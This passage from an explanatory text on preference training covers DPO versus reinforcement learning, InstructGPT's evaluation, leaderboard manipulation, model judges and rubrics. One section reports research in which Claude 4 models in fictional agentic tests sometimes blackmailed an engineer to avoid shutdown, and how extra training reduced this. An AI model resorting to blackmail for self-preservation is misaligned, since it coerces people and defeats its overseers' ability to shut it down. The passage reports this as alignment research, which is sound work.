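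Reinforcement learning seems to give somewhat better results than DPO. In his 2026 review of the evidence, Lambert concludes that DPO and its variants perform slightly worse in several comparisons, including some with controlled data. Zeng and colleagues call reinforcement learning a necessary step for getting the most out of a model. They cite an earlier experiment on human preference data in which GPT-4 picked the PPO model's answer 42 percent of the time and the DPO model's 30 percent, with 28 percent ties. That is a real advantage, but a single comparison judged by a model is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is necessary.

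Much of the gap may come from the data, since PPO learns from answers the model has just written and ordinary DPO learns from old ones. Online versions of DPO reduce the difference by collecting new answers and preferences during training. The *CroCo* experiment supports this explanation, since DPO worked much better there on a model's own answers than on another model's. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data, and he recommends that most people begin with DPO because it is simple and works well.

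### What open recipes use

Open recipes are divided between the two methods, and some of the newest combine reinforcement learning with distillation:

| Recipe | How it trains on preferences |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | DPO on about a million pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 | Direct training on pairs, in the style of DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A final stage of reinforcement learning that mixes checkable problems with reward models |
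| Nemotron 3 Super | A separate RLHF stage after the checkable tasks |
| Nemotron 3.5 | RLHF for a chat teacher, whose behaviour the final model then learns |

The specialist-teacher approach is spreading. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 distils nine specialists into one model, and that DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten. GLM-5 also uses this kind of distillation, but only after three stages of reinforcement learning.

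The DPO recipes depend heavily on synthetic comparisons. For Tülu 3, a strong model judged the answers, some of which came from the model in training. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 separately arrived at a cheaper method. They took the preferred answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. The theory is that a clear difference in quality matters more than which models wrote the answers. No person has to judge such a pair, but a model can only learn from it to prefer what the larger Qwen model already does better than the smaller one.

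## Testing whether the model improved

A model's reward can rise while its answers get worse, so OpenAI couldn't rely on the reward model to show that training had worked. It turned to its labelers again, asking them to judge the model's answers to 3,196 test prompts from customers who hadn't contributed to the training data.

Labelers compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues chose this baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range. A much weaker one would have lost almost every comparison, making the better models hard to tell apart.

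Labelers also rated every answer from 1 to 7 and judged it on 11 yes-or-no questions, because a win rate doesn't show what was wrong with the losing answer. Only four faults were common enough to show reliable differences between models: ignoring the instruction, breaking an explicit limit such as a maximum number of paragraphs, inventing facts, and writing something unsuitable for a customer assistant. All four were less common in InstructGPT's answers than in GPT-3's. Harmful advice and encouragement of violence were too rare to show whether training had reduced them.

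The prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage, since customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, many of them unfinished documents. The results were much the same, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

The main group of labelers could also have favored InstructGPT because they had produced its training data. But the held-out labelers, who had produced none of it, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. So the model hadn't just learned the preferences of particular labelers, though it could still have learned preferences common among people who do this kind of work.

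### What each stage added

All the results describe models built on GPT-3, which today's models have long overtaken. Their lasting interest is in how much each stage of training contributed. Even the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3, and the largest InstructGPT had these results against three opponents of its own size:

| Opponent | Comparisons that InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
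| GPT-3 with added text to make it follow instructions | 71% |
| SFT model | 73% |

Adding text to the prompt nearly doubled GPT-3's share of wins, from 15 to 29 percent, without further training. The prompted model was a demanding baseline because the researchers had chosen the text that gave GPT-3 the highest score on their reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues report a clear order from worst to best: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the added text, the SFT model, and the models trained by reinforcement learning. In the table, the SFT model seems to be slightly behind GPT-3 with the added text, but the difference is within the margins of error.

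Combining the win rates from two comparisons also doesn't accurately predict a third. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73 percent of the time, and the SFT model beat the one trained on FLAN's academic tasks 70 percent of the time. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN model about 87 percent of the time, but it won 78 percent. The win rates are therefore more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring how much better one is than another.

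The improvement over the SFT model isn't due to the reinforcement learning algorithm alone, because InstructGPT also benefited from all the labelers' rankings.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Ouyang and colleagues wanted an honest model, but honesty depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs. They could not determine what the model believed, so they measured whether its statements were true.

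Some tasks, such as summarizing an article, require the model to use only the information supplied. On these tasks, InstructGPT invented facts in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The improvement is large, but such tasks made up only about 12 percent of the test prompts.

The results were less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The researchers write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while in their results they call the improvement "small but significant". The second description is probably safer, because the first may be based on automatic scoring that overstated the gains. The researchers thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out this problem.

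The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size, although it was popular with labelers.

To test for toxicity, the researchers had models continue sentence openings, some of them rude or violent. When the researchers asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3, another effect of its tendency to follow harmful instructions.

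The SFT model was the least toxic, so a developer who measured only toxicity would have picked it, even though labelers liked its continuations least. The researchers suspect that many of those continuations were very short or broken.

The test for bias used pairs of similar sentences, such as one about a nurse and "her" patients and another about a nurse and "his" patients. If a model gives the first sentence a share *p* of the pair's total probability, its score is the entropy

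$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even split gives the highest possible score, 1, and a split of 0.8 to 0.2 gives 0.72. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3, so training hadn't reduced bias by this measure. When the researchers told InstructGPT to be respectful, its score fell, which counts as more bias.

That last result is hard to interpret because a model that went against the stereotype and gave "his" a probability of 0.8 would also score 0.72. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that models given such instructions seemed more certain of their choices, whether or not the choices were stereotyped.

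### Eating socks and firing cannonballs

The researchers chose two prompts to show mistakes that InstructGPT still made. One was the question of why it is important to eat socks after meditating. InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, then offered several theories, including one that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It ended by leaving the matter to each person's experience.

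Ouyang and colleagues blame a shortage of false-premise prompts, but the labelers' priorities may also have contributed. Helpfulness came first in training, and an answer that accepts a false premise can look more helpful than one that rejects the question. The reply also opens much like "It's not totally clear", the answer about Hillary Clinton that the final guidelines ruled out.

The other prompt was about the cannonball and the pumpkin, and here the researchers' instruction to reward uncertainty may have backfired. InstructGPT's answer included the possibility that the ball might obliterate the pumpkin, which is close to what the researchers expected, but only at the very end.

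A model can make mistakes like these and still have a high win rate. GPT-3 answered the pumpkin question by saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. Almost any labeler would prefer InstructGPT's evasive answer, so the comparison would count as a success. GPT-3's answer isn't a fair sample of what it could do, because the researchers hadn't helped it recognise that it should answer a question.

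InstructGPT also struggled with prompts that set several constraints at once, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. To address the problems with false premises and hedging, the researchers suggest having labelers search for prompts that make the model fail and adding those to the training data. Customers' prompts alone would include few questions with absurd premises, such as why people should eat socks.

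### Instructions unlike the training data

InstructGPT succeeded with French and code, though both were rare in its training data. This encouraged Ouyang and colleagues because developers can't have people supervise every task a model might perform.

Between about 1,000 and 4,500 of the 110,000 prompts were in more than 20 languages other than English. The range is wide because the researchers think their language classifier mistook some English prompts for other languages.

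In the code example, a user asked what a list was for in a short program that calculates binomial coefficients. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, as if the question were from an exam. InstructGPT explained what the list stored, though not quite correctly.

The researchers didn't measure how often either model succeeded at such tasks. They report that GPT-3 answered the question about code roughly half the time, so the single example exaggerates the difference between the models. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

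The examples still fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, since GPT-3's pretraining data included French and code. It's less clear that fine-tuning also teaches a model to behave well in unfamiliar situations.

### How well good behaviour carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic had trained its Claude 4 models to be helpful and harmless mainly on RLHF data from ordinary chat. This had worked for chatbots. But when researchers put the models in fictional scenarios where they acted on their own and used tools such as email, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown.

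The researchers tried several ways to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios:

| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more explanation of the AI's ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
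| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on a 28 times larger dataset of text about scenarios close to the test. This is also better evidence that the model learned something general, because the conversations are less like the test. In them, the user faces the dilemma, and the model has no tools or goals of its own. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit.

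Training on near-copies of the test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained after changing its methods.

When the researchers used the preference model (a reward model) from Anthropic's RLHF to select examples of good behaviour, the results were even worse than the 15 percent in the table. They think the preference model judged behaviour poorly in these settings. Claude, rather than a person, drafted the advice conversations and then rewrote its responses to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

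In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models given the same fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on those documents. Good examples therefore don't determine how a model will behave in other situations, since the same examples are consistent with many different principles.

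These methods haven't solved the problem. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's successes are consistent with this, because Kutasov and colleagues tested a limited range of situations, mostly on small and medium-sized models.

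Lindsey also warns that reading a model's outputs may catch fewer problems as models get better at reasoning without writing their thoughts down. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. That work could eventually help with the difficulty that led Ouyang and colleagues to measure truthfulness instead of honesty.

### Public votes and model judges

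Much chat model testing now takes place in public. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Reward models use the same formula to score individual answers, while Chatbot Arena uses it to score whole language models.

An arena avoids one weakness of OpenAI's test, because voters judge answers to their own prompts, so they don't have to guess what someone else wanted. But nobody trains the voters or gives them guidelines, and they may care about different things. Lambert writes that people generally attribute Llama 3's very high scores on Arena to its livelier personality and more succinct answers.

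Having a model judge the answers is faster and cheaper, though model judges have biases of their own. Lambert warns that RLHF often raises scores on tests such as AlpacaEval without a matching improvement on Arena. In April 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model outscored versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. He doesn't think any model of that size could match GPT-4 across a wide range of tasks at the time.

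Optimizing for preference scores can also weaken a model's other abilities. In 2023, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 team later chose a final version that was stronger at mathematics, coding and reasoning, even though model judges rated other versions higher for chat.

#### Correcting for length

Because both people and models tend to favour long answers, AlpacaEval and WildBench adjust their scores for length. A simple version of the adjustment assumes that

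$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(q+c\,\Delta)$$

where Δ is how much longer one model's answers are, *c* is the effect of length on the judge, and *q* is the advantage from everything else. The evaluators estimate *c* and *q* from many comparisons, then calculate what the win rate would be with Δ at zero.

Suppose a model wins 60 percent of comparisons, its answers are on average 200 words longer than the other model's, and every extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the value inside the brackets. A 60 percent win rate corresponds to a value of 0.41, and length accounts for 0.40 of that. If the answers were equally long, the model would win about 50 percent of the time.

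The adjustment discourages padding, but it can also undervalue an answer that is longer because it contains more useful advice. Starling Beta, a 2024 model, rose ten places on Arena after further training with a reward model. Its answers became longer, but Lambert thinks the extra length helped voters.

### How to game a preference ranking

The top rankings on a leaderboard can be fragile even when everyone votes honestly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes a method for finding the most influential votes, and shows that removing very few of them can change which models rank highest. Arenas for images, web design, search and longer conversations had the same weakness. This is a worst case, since removing the same number of votes at random would rarely change the top rankings, but it means that a narrow lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

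Someone who wants to change a ranking can add votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that adding a few hundred manipulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones could significantly change the top positions. Hiding the models' names from voters offers little protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that researchers could accurately identify which model wrote an answer, which would let an attacker consistently vote for or against that model.

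They ran these attacks only in simulations and told the Arena team about them in August 2024. They worked with the team on defences, such as requiring voters to log in, limiting how often they can vote and detecting suspicious patterns. These defences make rigging more expensive, but they don't stop a company from gaining an advantage with genuine votes.

A developer can raise a model's rank without improving it by entering additional models. Suppose voters prefer model R to model T by 52 votes to 48, so R ranks first. T's developer then enters a third model, V, which loses to T by 40 votes to 60 but ties with R at 50 each. T now has 108 wins and R has 102. When every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by total wins, so T takes first place although most voters still prefer R to T.

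This works because real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If they did, adding V wouldn't change the order of the other two, apart from random error.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) used data from public leaderboards to test this tactic and two others: casting strategic votes (including votes between unrelated models) and entering prompts that suit a particular model. Each tactic alone could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. Nearly every model tested could benefit. These figures are the largest gains found and don't show how much cheating actually happens.

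Developers can also gain an advantage within an arena's rules. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena let some companies test models privately without publishing every result, and Meta tried 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, random error would make some score higher than others. The best score would be about two standard errors too high on average, so if the standard error were 5 points, a company that published only that score would gain about 10 points by luck. Scoring the chosen variant on new votes would remove this advantage.

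Companies also had unequal access to data from the arena. In an experiment, training on such data raised a model's score by up to 112 percent in relative terms on Arena Hard, whose prompts come from the same source. InstructGPT had a similar advantage over GPT-3, since OpenAI trained and tested it on prompts from the same web page. That was reasonable when the goal was to serve the page's users. On a public leaderboard, the same kind of training can make a model look better for everyone when it has mostly improved at what the arena's visitors ask.

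## Using a model as the judge

Tests such as AlpacaEval use a model to compare finished systems, but a model's judgments can also serve as training data. A developer shows a model two answers to a prompt, asks which is better, and records its choice as if a human labeler had made it. Lambert traces the popularity of DPO to UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset that was the first prominent set of comparisons judged by a model.

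### From two answers to a label

The judge's prompt contains the user's request, two answers labelled A and B, and guidance on what makes one answer better than the other. In early systems, the prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the developer compared the probabilities that the judge assigned to "A" and "B" as the next token. For example, if the judge assigned 0.60 to "A", 0.20 to "B" and the rest to other tokens, A's share of the two was 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Today the judge usually writes out its reasoning before picking an answer.

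Many judges favor whichever answer comes first, so developers often run the comparison twice, swapping the order, and average the scores. If a judge gives a specific list of career ideas 0.75 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, the average is 0.65. A judge that always gave the first answer 0.7, regardless of content, would give each answer an average of 0.5, which shows no preference based on content.

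The reward model can train on these fractions directly. If *q* is the judge's share for A, the loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-q)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

With *q* at 0.65, the loss is lowest when A scores about 0.62 higher than B. But 0.65 reflects the judge's own uncertainty, and the share of people who would prefer A could differ. Using *q* may therefore not be the easy fix it seems for OpenAI's data, where a single label per pair made every choice look unanimous.

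In *RLAIF* (2023), an early test of this approach, Lee and colleagues at Google trained one summarization model on human comparisons and another on a model's comparisons. People preferred each to an SFT model about 70 percent of the time, and liked the two about equally. Lambert notes that claims that models could completely replace human judges held up best when researchers tested only chat. Later studies with broader tests, including some reasoning, got the best results by sending difficult items to people and the rest to a model.

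### Judging against written principles

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known form of AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a model uses it to produce demonstrations and comparisons.

For the demonstrations, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers. Suppose it drafts a reply to the career prompt that advises the user to resign at once and includes the claim that most people who quit are happier within a month. The developer's program picks a principle at random, perhaps "Is the answer truthful?", and prompts the model to revise the draft to follow it. The model removes the unsupported claim about happiness. Another principle might then lead it to soften the advice to resign. After several rounds, the developer keeps only the original prompt and the last version. Fine-tuning on many such examples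 trains the model to give the revised kind of answer straight away, without seeing the principles.

To make the comparisons, a model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, and chooses the answer that is better and fits the principle more closely. The reward model and reinforcement learning then work as they do with human comparisons.

A drawback of drawing principles at random is that the balance between them depends partly on how often each one comes up. If the judge model compares one pair for truthfulness and the next for kindness, the reward model learns some blend of the two. OpenAI's guidelines, by contrast, specified when labelers should prefer a more helpful answer to a more truthful one.

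Anthropic replaced human judges with a model only for harmfulness, and still trained on people's comparisons for helpfulness. This division made sense because a company can write down much of its policy on harmful requests and may not want labelers to read thousands of disturbing answers. Lambert calls Anthropic's method the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF, and says few of the many later extensions have clearly improved on it.

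### Price, noise and bias

According to Lambert, one human comparison in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A judgment from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. At those prices, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost at least $1.4 million from people and under $14,000 from a model. The lower price made it possible for researchers without large budgets to experiment with RLHF.

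Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while a model's comparisons have the reverse. Noise is error that varies from one judgment to the next, and bias is error that is consistently in the same direction.

Suppose three labelers each pick the better answer 73 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

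which is 82 percent when *p* is 0.73. With five labelers it is 87 percent.

A judge that always picks the longer answer, in a dataset where the longer answer is better 73 percent of the time, is as accurate as one of the labelers, but asking it repeatedly doesn't make it more accurate. Its mistakes are also more harmful in training. When the shorter answer is better, a typical labeler still picks it 73 percent of the time, so a reward model can learn what makes it better. The biased judge never picks the shorter answer, so a reward model trained on its choices learns to prefer longer answers.

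Real labelers and judges don't fit this rule neatly. People can also share a bias, like the lawyers who seemed to prefer longer legal work, and then a majority vote doesn't help. Several studies have found models inconsistent as evaluators, though sampling a judge repeatedly can reduce that part of the error. The rule is best read as a warning about where to look for problems. Bad human data tends to show up early as disagreement, while bad model data can look clean until the trained model starts to behave oddly.

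Lambert recommends that beginners try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human feedback later. He reports that leading companies treat their human comparisons as a major competitive advantage, though academic experiments often find AI-generated ones about as good. The companies may have better evidence than the academics, perhaps because human data gives them finer control over how a product behaves. But they publish little about it, and Lambert knows of no study that has tested this explanation.

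### Sending some comparisons to people

If people and models misjudge different items, a developer can try to work out which items each should judge. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes HyPER, the Allen Institute for AI's system for doing this.

The researchers first built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons that both crowdworkers and GPT-4 had judged. They then made many versions of the dataset, each with a different selection of human and GPT-4 labels, and trained a reward model on each. For each version, they counted how many items of each kind people had labeled, such as items with long prompts or two very similar answers. They fitted a quadratic formula that predicts a reward model's score on RewardBench from those counts. The squared terms matter because the benefit of having people label more items of one kind can level off or reverse.

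With the formula, they could simulate many mixtures without training on any of them and choose the one with the highest predicted score. On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37 percent human labels beat human labels alone. They found similar patterns in three other datasets. Once the formula exists, labelling 10,000 items with the MultiPref mixture would cost less than $3,800 instead of $10,000, at Lambert's lowest price for a human judgment.

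Human judgment helped most when a request raised moderate safety concerns or had a moderately complicated set of goals and constraints. Miranda suggests that simple items don't need a person, and that the most complicated ones may be at least as hard for people as for a model. The plain career prompt would probably go to the model, but it might go to a person if the user added that they support two children, can't move and have already tried talking to their manager.

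The researchers weakened the result by evaluating the mixtures on RewardBench, the same benchmark they had used to choose them. High RewardBench scores are a poor guide to general quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench weren't consistently better on seven newer tests than those scoring around 80. The labels also date from 2024 and came from GPT-4 and crowdworkers. A stronger model would presumably need human help with fewer or different items. The finding that a mixture can beat human labels alone is more likely to last than the figure of 37 percent.

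### People steering the model's labels

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI used human labels mainly to guide a model's labeling. They started with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, many of them judged by models and of doubtful quality. They wanted to find out which of the recorded choices were right.

People labeled a small share of the comparisons under strict rules, and the researchers called these labels gold. The labelers had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the decision themselves. Models labeled a larger share, and the researchers called those labels silver.

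The work went in cycles:

1. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, they searched the unchecked data for similar pairs, and took more of them where the reward model had done badly. If it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.5 or less, they took eight. At 0.6 they took four, and at 0.9 only one.
3. Several models judged the new pairs, with similar gold examples in the prompt to show how people had decided. The researchers combined repeated judgments from each model, then combined the models, to reduce the influence of any one model's bias.
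4. People checked more pairs, and the cycle began again.

Eight cycles produced about a million comparisons. The researchers processed the remaining tens of millions without further human involvement. They kept a recorded choice if the best reward model agreed with it, and otherwise used the model judges, again with gold examples provided. They also trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone and used it as a further check.

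This left 26 million comparisons. The best reward model trained on them, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. When the researchers reversed the recorded choice in each of the 14 million rejected comparisons and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6.

#### What the people added

The researchers ran smaller experiments on the first cycle to test whether people were needed, since the quality of these reward models doesn't show that by itself. Each experiment started from the same initial reward model and changed only how the new data was checked. The average score rose by 2.3 when people checked the data, and by 0.1, which could be chance, when models checked it without human examples. Giving the model judges similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 over their unaided labels.

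A second experiment varied what the people had to work with:

| What labelers could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full rules, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same labelers worked on a different set of comparisons each time. Before the experiment, the researchers checked that the three sets were about equally good for training, and found scores within 0.6 of each other. The gain of 0.4 from people working unaided is smaller than that, so it might only reflect differences between the sets, but the gain of 3.2 is far too large for those differences to explain.

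This is some of the best evidence that human judgment still adds something to AI feedback, though it doesn't fully support either side of the argument. People who just read two answers and picked one, as most labelers have done since InstructGPT, were hardly more useful here than a model. The large gain came from people who looked things up, ran the code and consulted models before deciding. Some of that gain may have come from the tools. The experiment didn't include a model judge with a search engine and the same rules, which would be easy to build by 2026. Liu and colleagues also say that the model judges they used may have been too weak. The experiment covers only one of the eight cycles, because repeating them all for every variant would have taken too long.

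More data did not make up for a lack of checking. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons left the reward model no better than the researchers' starting model. About 290,000 checked comparisons were enough to beat the previous best open model.

### Correcting the bias afterwards

A developer with many labels from a biased judge may be able to correct for the bias without relabelling everything, using an idea from survey statistics. Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new model on 70 percent of them. On a separate 500 prompts, the judge prefers the new model 68 percent of the time, but people prefer it only 58 percent of the time. The judge's figure seems to be 10 points too high, so a better estimate for the 10,000 prompts is 60 percent.

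The 500 human judgments alone would give 58 percent, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the judge and the people disagreed on only 50 of the 500 prompts, always in the new model's favour, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The human judgments are needed only to estimate the disagreement, which takes fewer labels when the judge is usually right.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to training. Their version of DPO calculates the usual loss on *N* comparisons labelled by a model, then subtracts an estimate of how far the judge's bias has distorted it:

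$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}}\ell(\hat z)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}w\,\big[\ell(\hat z)-\ell(z)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the DPO loss for one pair, ẑ is the judge's choice and *z* is the person's. The judge must also label the *n* human comparisons, so that each has both labels. The weight *w* adjusts for answers in the human sample that came from a different model than the AI-labelled answers did. It counts a pair more heavily if the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers would have been likely to produce it. When the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero, so the pair changes nothing.

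The researchers tested this on summaries, with a small Qwen model as the judge. They deliberately made it favour longer summaries, until it agreed with the trusted labels only 63 percent of the time. One fifth of the comparisons had trusted labels. They measured how often each trained model's summaries beat reference summaries, according to two other models:

| Training | Win rate, judged by Claude Haiku 5.5 | Win rate, judged by GPT-6 Luna |
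|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| DPO with the correction | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| DPO with trusted labels throughout | 81.6% | 77.2% |

The correction closed between a quarter and two fifths of the gap. With trusted labels for only 5 percent of comparisons, it still added 2.4 points with Haiku as the judge, but 0.4 with GPT as the judge, which is within the margin of error. A second method, which generates new answers during training, was less reliable. With 30 percent trusted labels, it did worse than the uncorrected version with GPT as the judge, though a variant that gave the trusted labels extra weight did better.

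This experiment used no human labels. Haiku supplied the "trusted" labels and was also one of the two final judges, so the results show that the method can move a model away from one judge's preferences and towards another's. The method should work the same way with human labels, which are noisier. But it treats the trusted labels as correct, so if the people in the sample also prefer long answers, the correction will move the model towards their bias.

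### What model judges miss

The correction is only as good as the sample, so it helps to know where judges and people are likely to disagree. Length and order are easy to deal with, since a developer can measure both, but a judge's preference for its own writing is harder. Zheng and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that GPT-4 rated its own answers more favourably than people did, by about 10 percentage points, and that an early Claude did so by about 25. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of the effect. Lambert treats the effect as established by later work.

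The bias may arise because a judge favours text to which it assigns a high probability. Xia and colleagues simulated the bias by making their judge do this. If this explanation is right, the bias should extend to related models. A student trained on the judge's answers, for example, will write text to which the judge assigns a high probability, so the judge would rate it too highly. Using a judge from another developer reduces the risk, although models increasingly learn from one another's text. Researchers have also trained models specially for judging, such as Prometheus, but few published recipes use them. Lambert thinks the leading general models are now good enough, except where the task depends on private information.

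#### Requests that divide people

Model judges also have trouble with matters of taste. Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) using open-ended requests. They collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each item, enough to distinguish an answer that everyone finds fairly good from one that some people love and others dislike. Language models, reward models and model judges all matched people's ratings less well where people disagreed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

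A model judge that picks an encouraging list of career ideas with a probability of 0.65 may be a fair guide to human preferences when most people would agree, but a poor one when they are split between encouragement and bluntness. A single labeler's label is also least informative when people are split, but a developer can hire more labelers to measure the split.

The title refers to another of the study's findings, that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. If their judgments are as similar as their answers, a panel of five models is far from equivalent to five independent judges, and it won't produce the gain from 73 to 87 percent.

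#### Research proposals

Expert judgment with no checkable answer is an even harder test. Baig, Joren and Benton published such a test in August 2026, *TASTE* ("AI Safety Taste Evaluation"), which is unrelated to the graphic-design dataset of the same name. The model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and its score measures its agreement with experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals and includes only judgments that researchers made with strong confidence and scores at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable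 from guessing.

Strength in other areas didn't seem to carry over. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, which carry out tasks on their own, but both scored close to chance here. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the results can't reliably rank the models.

The comparison somewhat favors the researchers, who had discussions that the models did not. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and the confidence filter raised agreement to 68 percent, and keeping only the clear differences in score raised it to 77 percent. As in the Skywork experiment, people's first impressions were of little use, and the useful judgments came from the work that followed.

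Some of the models' errors may also be specific to the set-up. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. That leaves only about four correct choices among the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models shown such pairs give too much weight to how closely each proposal answers the question.

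Agreeing with experts is also different from being right, since the researchers could be wrong about which proposals would work. A model that fails to predict what experts like could still have good ideas, but that failure is a problem for a developer who wants to train on expert preferences.

### Writing the standard

When a model does the judging, people can focus on telling it what to look for. A constitution sets out principles for every prompt, while a rubric lists criteria for a single prompt. The judge checks each criterion in the rubric, and the total becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert dates the spread of rubrics in training to late 2024 and 2025, when developers were trying to extend the methods that work for mathematics to questions without checkable answers. Rubrics have since improved models' scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

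In one of his examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric has ten items, five marked as hard rules and five as principles. One hard rule is that the answer names exactly five artifacts, which almost any judge can check. Another is that it conveys "a sense of intrigue and mystery". Whether an answer does that is still a matter of taste, so items like this can let the judge's biases back in.

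A rubric for the career prompt might give 5 points for exactly five ideas, 4 more if each is specific enough to act on, and 2 for a considerate tone, with 2 points off for an unsupported factual claim. Of the two outputs used earlier to explain OpenAI's guidelines, the one with five specific ideas and a dubious statistic gets 9 points, and the one with five vague but harmless ideas gets 7. If the penalty were 5 points, the first would drop to 6 and lose. Someone has to decide how many points to deduct for such a claim, and a rubric at least puts that decision in writing, where others can dispute it.

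Models write many rubrics themselves. In one prompt that Lambert reproduces, a model reads a science question and an ideal answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 5, or −1 or −2 if the criterion describes a common mistake. This is cheap compared with hiring scientists, but the rubric can reward only what the model or the ideal answer's author thought of.

OpenAI used experts instead for *HealthBench* (2025), a test built on 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 doctors wrote 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and a model checks answers against them. The criteria don't go out of date as models improve, unlike comparisons between old answers.

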